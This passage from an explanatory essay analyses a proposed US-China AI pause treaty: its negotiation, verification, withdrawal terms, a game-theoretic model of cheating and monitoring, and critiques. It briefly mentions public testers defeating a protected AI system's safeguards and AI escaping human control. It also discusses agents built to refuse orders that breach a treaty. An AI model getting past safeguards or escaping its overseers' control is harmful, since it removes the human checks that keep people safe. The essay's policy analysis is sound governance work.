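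However, an agreement between two countries would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause might gain a couple of years before a developer in another country caught up, and the two governments would have to bring in other countries during that time. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends starting with wide membership instead, in a system centered on the United Nations. That would give smaller countries more say, but the WTO's record suggests the talks would be slow.

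An AI treaty would also ask for commitments that no country has made before, such as admitting foreign inspectors to data centers. Lechner and Wüthrich found that new commitments lengthened talks only among democracies, so their result may apply to the American side of a negotiation but not the Chinese side. Negotiators would also have no earlier agreement to copy.

Trade deals create groups that defend them, as American farmers defended NAFTA in 2017. The main benefit of an AI treaty would be preventing a disaster, which is hard to show to voters. Its costs would fall on AI developers, chipmakers and their shareholders, who would have good reason to lobby against it. Firms that make monitoring equipment might come to defend the treaty, but they would probably be much smaller than the developers and chipmakers.

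Under the Iran deal, Iran accepted nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief. In an AI pause, both sides would give up the same thing, and if one restarted, the other could too. Iran could not respond in kind when the United States restored its sanctions. It could expand its nuclear program, but it could not recover its lost trade.

Equal limits may still seem unfair. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan, while China might object to a pause that kept it in second place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, because it seemed to preserve American dominance. The same work concludes that the Non-Proliferation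 Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

Critics of nuclear comparisons point out that AI has many civilian uses, is harder to detect and comes mostly from private companies, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that these differences can help show which nuclear policies would fail for AI, which is useful to know.

The most important difference from both cases may be that a country could gain more by leaving an AI treaty, which makes breaking it more tempting. Trade can resume after a withdrawal, and in early 2022 Iran could still have reversed most of its breaches. But a country that left an AI treaty and built a decisive lead would have little reason to return, and the others might have no way to catch up.

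An AI treaty could also leave much less time to respond to violations than the Iran deal, which kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, argues that some crucial step in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might take months. He expects chips to be easier to track than uranium, because the industry depends on single companies such as TSMC, which makes advanced chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that produce them. Inspectors could probably follow the ten largest data centers, but they would struggle to follow the largest thousand, or to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

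### The draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think developers are not on track to make such systems safe before building them.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the upper limit. Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those clusters in monitored facilities. The draft also restricts some research, because better methods can make AI more capable without more chips.

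Slow talks would weaken the limit before it took effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Over 28 months, the average for trade talks, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 13 (3^(28/12)). To keep the same ceiling on capability, negotiators would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 8 × 10²² by the time they finished.

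An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement and could amend it by consensus. This could make amendments quick, but other members would have to accept rules that two governments can rewrite.

The council must also agree by consensus before inspectors visit a suspected secret site. This wording would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory, whereas no government could veto the Iran deal's snapback procedure. Each country's intelligence services would also watch the other country, which would limit the damage from a veto but not replace an inspection. If the council does agree, the host country has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal.

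Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might get there:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and developing ways to verify limits.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before major training runs.
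3. The two governments negotiate limits with other countries and test the inspection methods.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Members use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and to prepare for its effects on society.
6. They apply what they have learned and develop superintelligence under continued safeguards.

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, which resembles a small part of stage 2 of the plan. The plan has no dates, and its gradual approach follows the history of arms control. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, there may be too little time for even the early stages.

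The treaty itself would start quickly. On the first day, authorities would begin monitoring clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 H100 chips, followed by those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Bringing the smallest covered clusters under monitoring would take about two years. This schedule assumes governments already know where most of the large clusters are.

### Leaving the draft treaty

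The draft treaty has no end date. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but unlike the USMCA, the agreement would continue if they disagreed. Fearon's model suggests this permanence would make the first negotiation harder.

Under the draft treaty, a member may leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording common in arms treaties. During the notice period, it must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other members may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They would normally try sanctions first, but the draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

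Scher and colleagues say these exit duties go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have the strongest reason to ignore the duties. An American president could also complete the 12-month notice period within a single term.

The commentary on the draft suggests firmer options, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or placing important data centers in third countries. A new president could change American policy but could not take back a switch that China already held, so the switches would bind later governments more tightly than any withdrawal clause. They would also give a rival control over part of the American economy, so Congress would probably be very reluctant to approve them.

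### When should the limits end?

Finke asks how governments would know when they could safely relax limits on AI. The conditions that most accurately indicate safety tend to be hard to verify. Governments could easily count the years without a serious AI accident, but a good record with limited systems would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

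Safety tests can mislead too. In one case Finke cites, hired testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. Once anyone could take part, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore recommends imposing limits at once and deciding later what would justify relaxing them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

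A five-year term always includes a US presidential election. The expiry date would also give a reluctant government leverage, much as the USMCA review did for the United States. A member that feared a renewed race less than the others did could demand concessions in exchange for agreeing to an extension. Finke notes that developers who expected the limits to end could use the last years to prepare for a rapid restart.

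Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of an advanced data center so far took about four months, so members that saw the work begin would have to be free to respond within that time. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice because they worry more that a member will leave in order to race.

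The better choice depends on how well members can track chips. If they could see an outsider's plans a year ahead, or stop it from buying the chips, they would not need to exit so quickly. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

### Gan's model of a pause

A pause could become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

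When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips during the pause and double their computing power every six months. If the follower secretly restarted after a year, it would catch up in 8.6 months. If it restarted after two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the leader would have to discover the breach and restart its own program.

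The model gives each government these payoffs:

| Outcome | Value to the government |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5, minus the cost of monitoring |
| It breaks the pause and the other responds too late | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the other races | 0.6 |

Gan then works out how much monitoring an agreement needs and how much governments would pay for:

1. Monitoring discovers a breach at a rate of *m* a month, and a discovery is useful only within the first *w* months. The chance of missing the breach for that long is e^(−*mw*).
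2. A government that cheats gets 3.2 if the other side misses the breach and 1.0 if it finds out in time and restarts. Cheating does not pay if 2.5 is at least 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)). This requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*.
3. Monitoring costs each government 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and neither government will pay more than that, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056.
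4. Both conditions hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
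| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower also matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheater could no longer catch up before the planned restart, so the model stops applying and cooperation does not necessarily collapse.

"Cooperation holds" also means only that a government does not gain, on average, by cheating. At the start of the pause, monitoring meets that condition if it catches 32% of breaches in time. A government that wanted to catch 90% in time would need an *m* of ln(10)/12, or 0.19, which is more than three times the level either side would pay for.

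### How far to trust Gan's dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so the dates in the example are not forecasts. The model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. It fixes the time for responding to a breach by the leader at 12 months. It leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn and includes only one round of government decisions. Even when cooperation is possible, a race remains a stable outcome, because neither government would want to stop alone.

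The results depend heavily on how dangerous a race would be. The 18.9-month figure assumes fairly mild risks, which Gan picked for the example. The rest of the model uses a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, the leader's threat to restart is not believable, because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, cooperation is worth less and holds for only about three days.

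As long as computing power keeps growing, a secret program can catch up faster each month, and this general point depends less on these numbers. A treaty that also capped the number of chips could slow its progress, though governments would have to verify the cap.

Other proposals have slower timetables. The draft superintelligence treaty has its first review conference after 36 months, although its council could tighten monitoring sooner. Gan also discusses *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A five-year pause would probably need cheaper monitoring or shared safety research to last. In the project's November forecast, AI that can replace the best researchers arrives two years before the scenario's deal.

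### Would rivals cheat?

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, *Lawfare*, 2025) argues that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but refuse binding limits. McBride and Thierer expect countries to cheat when their security is at stake, and authoritarian rivals to use American restraint to catch up. They also think monitoring would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are very unlikely to grant.

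There is some historical support for the fear of cheating. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, as Finke notes. But sometimes an authoritarian government complies and a democracy withdraws, as when the United States left the nuclear deal while Iran was keeping its commitments.

The argument about catching up is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. In Gan's model, the United States could pause for only 12 months before its rival overtook it. A joint pause would require the rival to stop too, so the main issue is whether the United States could verify that it had.

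The answer probably differs between chips and research. McBride and Thierer accept that governments could monitor nuclear weapons because the components were scarce and hard to move, and large clusters of AI chips share some of those features. But they warn that advanced training is becoming cheaper. Scher and colleagues agree, so their draft restricts research as well as chips. It would enforce the research restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. These methods are much weaker than counting chips, so the objection is strongest against the research restrictions.

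### Is it too early for a treaty?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht objects to the timing of most proposals, arguing that meaningful agreements follow a political crisis or a burden that governments already feel. The great naval powers limited their fleets in 1922 because Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht also sees the Iran deal as a reaction, since the danger of nuclear weapons was already obvious.

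Leicht argues that a treaty negotiated earlier would face changing priorities. Each time a government realized that AI mattered more than it had thought, senior officials would take over and distrust the compromises their juniors had made. Leicht cites the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical regulation and almost failed once AI became politically important. The AI summits also fit this account, because their focus shifted away from catastrophic risk within two years of the Bletchley summit.

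The nuclear accident convention supports part of Leicht's case, because it took the Chernobyl disaster to get states to agree to it. But it also shows the value of building institutions early, since negotiators could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency and its guidelines already existed.

Scher and colleagues give a different reason not to wait. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires much more intrusive inspection. If the first disaster were severe enough, governments might have no chance to react. Leicht concedes that waiting until everyone understands AI could mean acting far too late, and that agreements made in a crisis can be bad.

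A crisis does not guarantee a treaty either. According to Hatz, governments seriously considered radical plans to control nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951, and the most ambitious ones failed.

### Could one page be enough?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks an AI deal between the United States and China should be easy. "This is like a one-page document," he said in September 2026. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), which quotes him, is skeptical. American officials had hoped for a joint working group with the authority to negotiate, but after many delays they got a meeting that covered both AI and trade.

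Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, reports the terms Altman had in mind. The two countries would set rules for developing AI, testing it and monitoring its alignment, which is whether it does what its developers intend. Both countries or an international body would oversee the rules and make sure neither side got far ahead.

One page could state these aims, but governments could not enforce them without agreeing on which tests count and what inspectors may see. Acton's warning about the vague memorandum between the United States and Iran applies here. A short text can work if it contains one clear limit that each side can check, as the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere did. But Altman told *Fortune* that a single ban, on AI that continuously improves itself, would probably not be enough.

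A one-page deal could refer to technical standards in another document, but governments would then have to negotiate those standards, which would probably take much longer than negotiating the deal itself. OpenAI published proposals for such standards about ten days after the interview (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

### What governments could prepare now

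Leicht recommends keeping short, narrow proposals ready, which leaders could adopt separately during a crisis. Having them ready would save time on points that governments already accept, but probably not where they disagree. For example, the 2008 Doha talks broke down over a farm safeguard that had been in the drafts for four years.

Inspection tools are probably the more valuable preparation. The superpowers could limit missiles partly because satellites had made them visible. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start locating chips, test inspections that use satellite data, and develop chips that can report their location and activity. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement possible even when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. A government can begin this work without a partner's consent, and the tools would be useful whether AI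 advanced quickly or slowly.

National laws that match a treaty could make it harder to abandon, as the law behind NAFTA's tariff cuts did. If Congress enacted limits on AI before a treaty was ready, the United States could also carry out the treaty sooner after signing it. In China the leadership controls the legislature, so a matching law there would restrain a future leader much less.

Acting first could also be dangerous if the rival kept racing. Gan tested a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high. It cut the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raised the global chance from 80% to 97%, because the follower caught up when both systems were most dangerous. A rule that held capability research to 5% of computing power and gave 25% to safety lowered the global chance to 41%. The effect of a national law therefore depends heavily on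 its design, and a government could reduce the risk by having its law take effect only when its rival's does.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions except where they would breach a chosen treaty. A government that relied on these agents could not simply order them to break the treaty. Other countries might then be able to monitor compliance less intrusively, and the agents would be less likely to exploit loopholes.

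The proposal works only if other governments can verify which agents a state uses, because the state could secretly keep using ordinary ones. It also does not cover agents that private actors deploy. The agents would also have to interpret disputed terms. The article discusses letting them apply the Vienna Convention's rules or creating a special body to settle disagreements, but American and Iranian officials could not agree on what "best efforts" required even though they had written the words themselves.

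A new government could order engineers to retrain or replace the agents. If other countries could see this happening, they would have warning that the government was preparing to leave the treaty, much as they do when a treaty requires a notice period.
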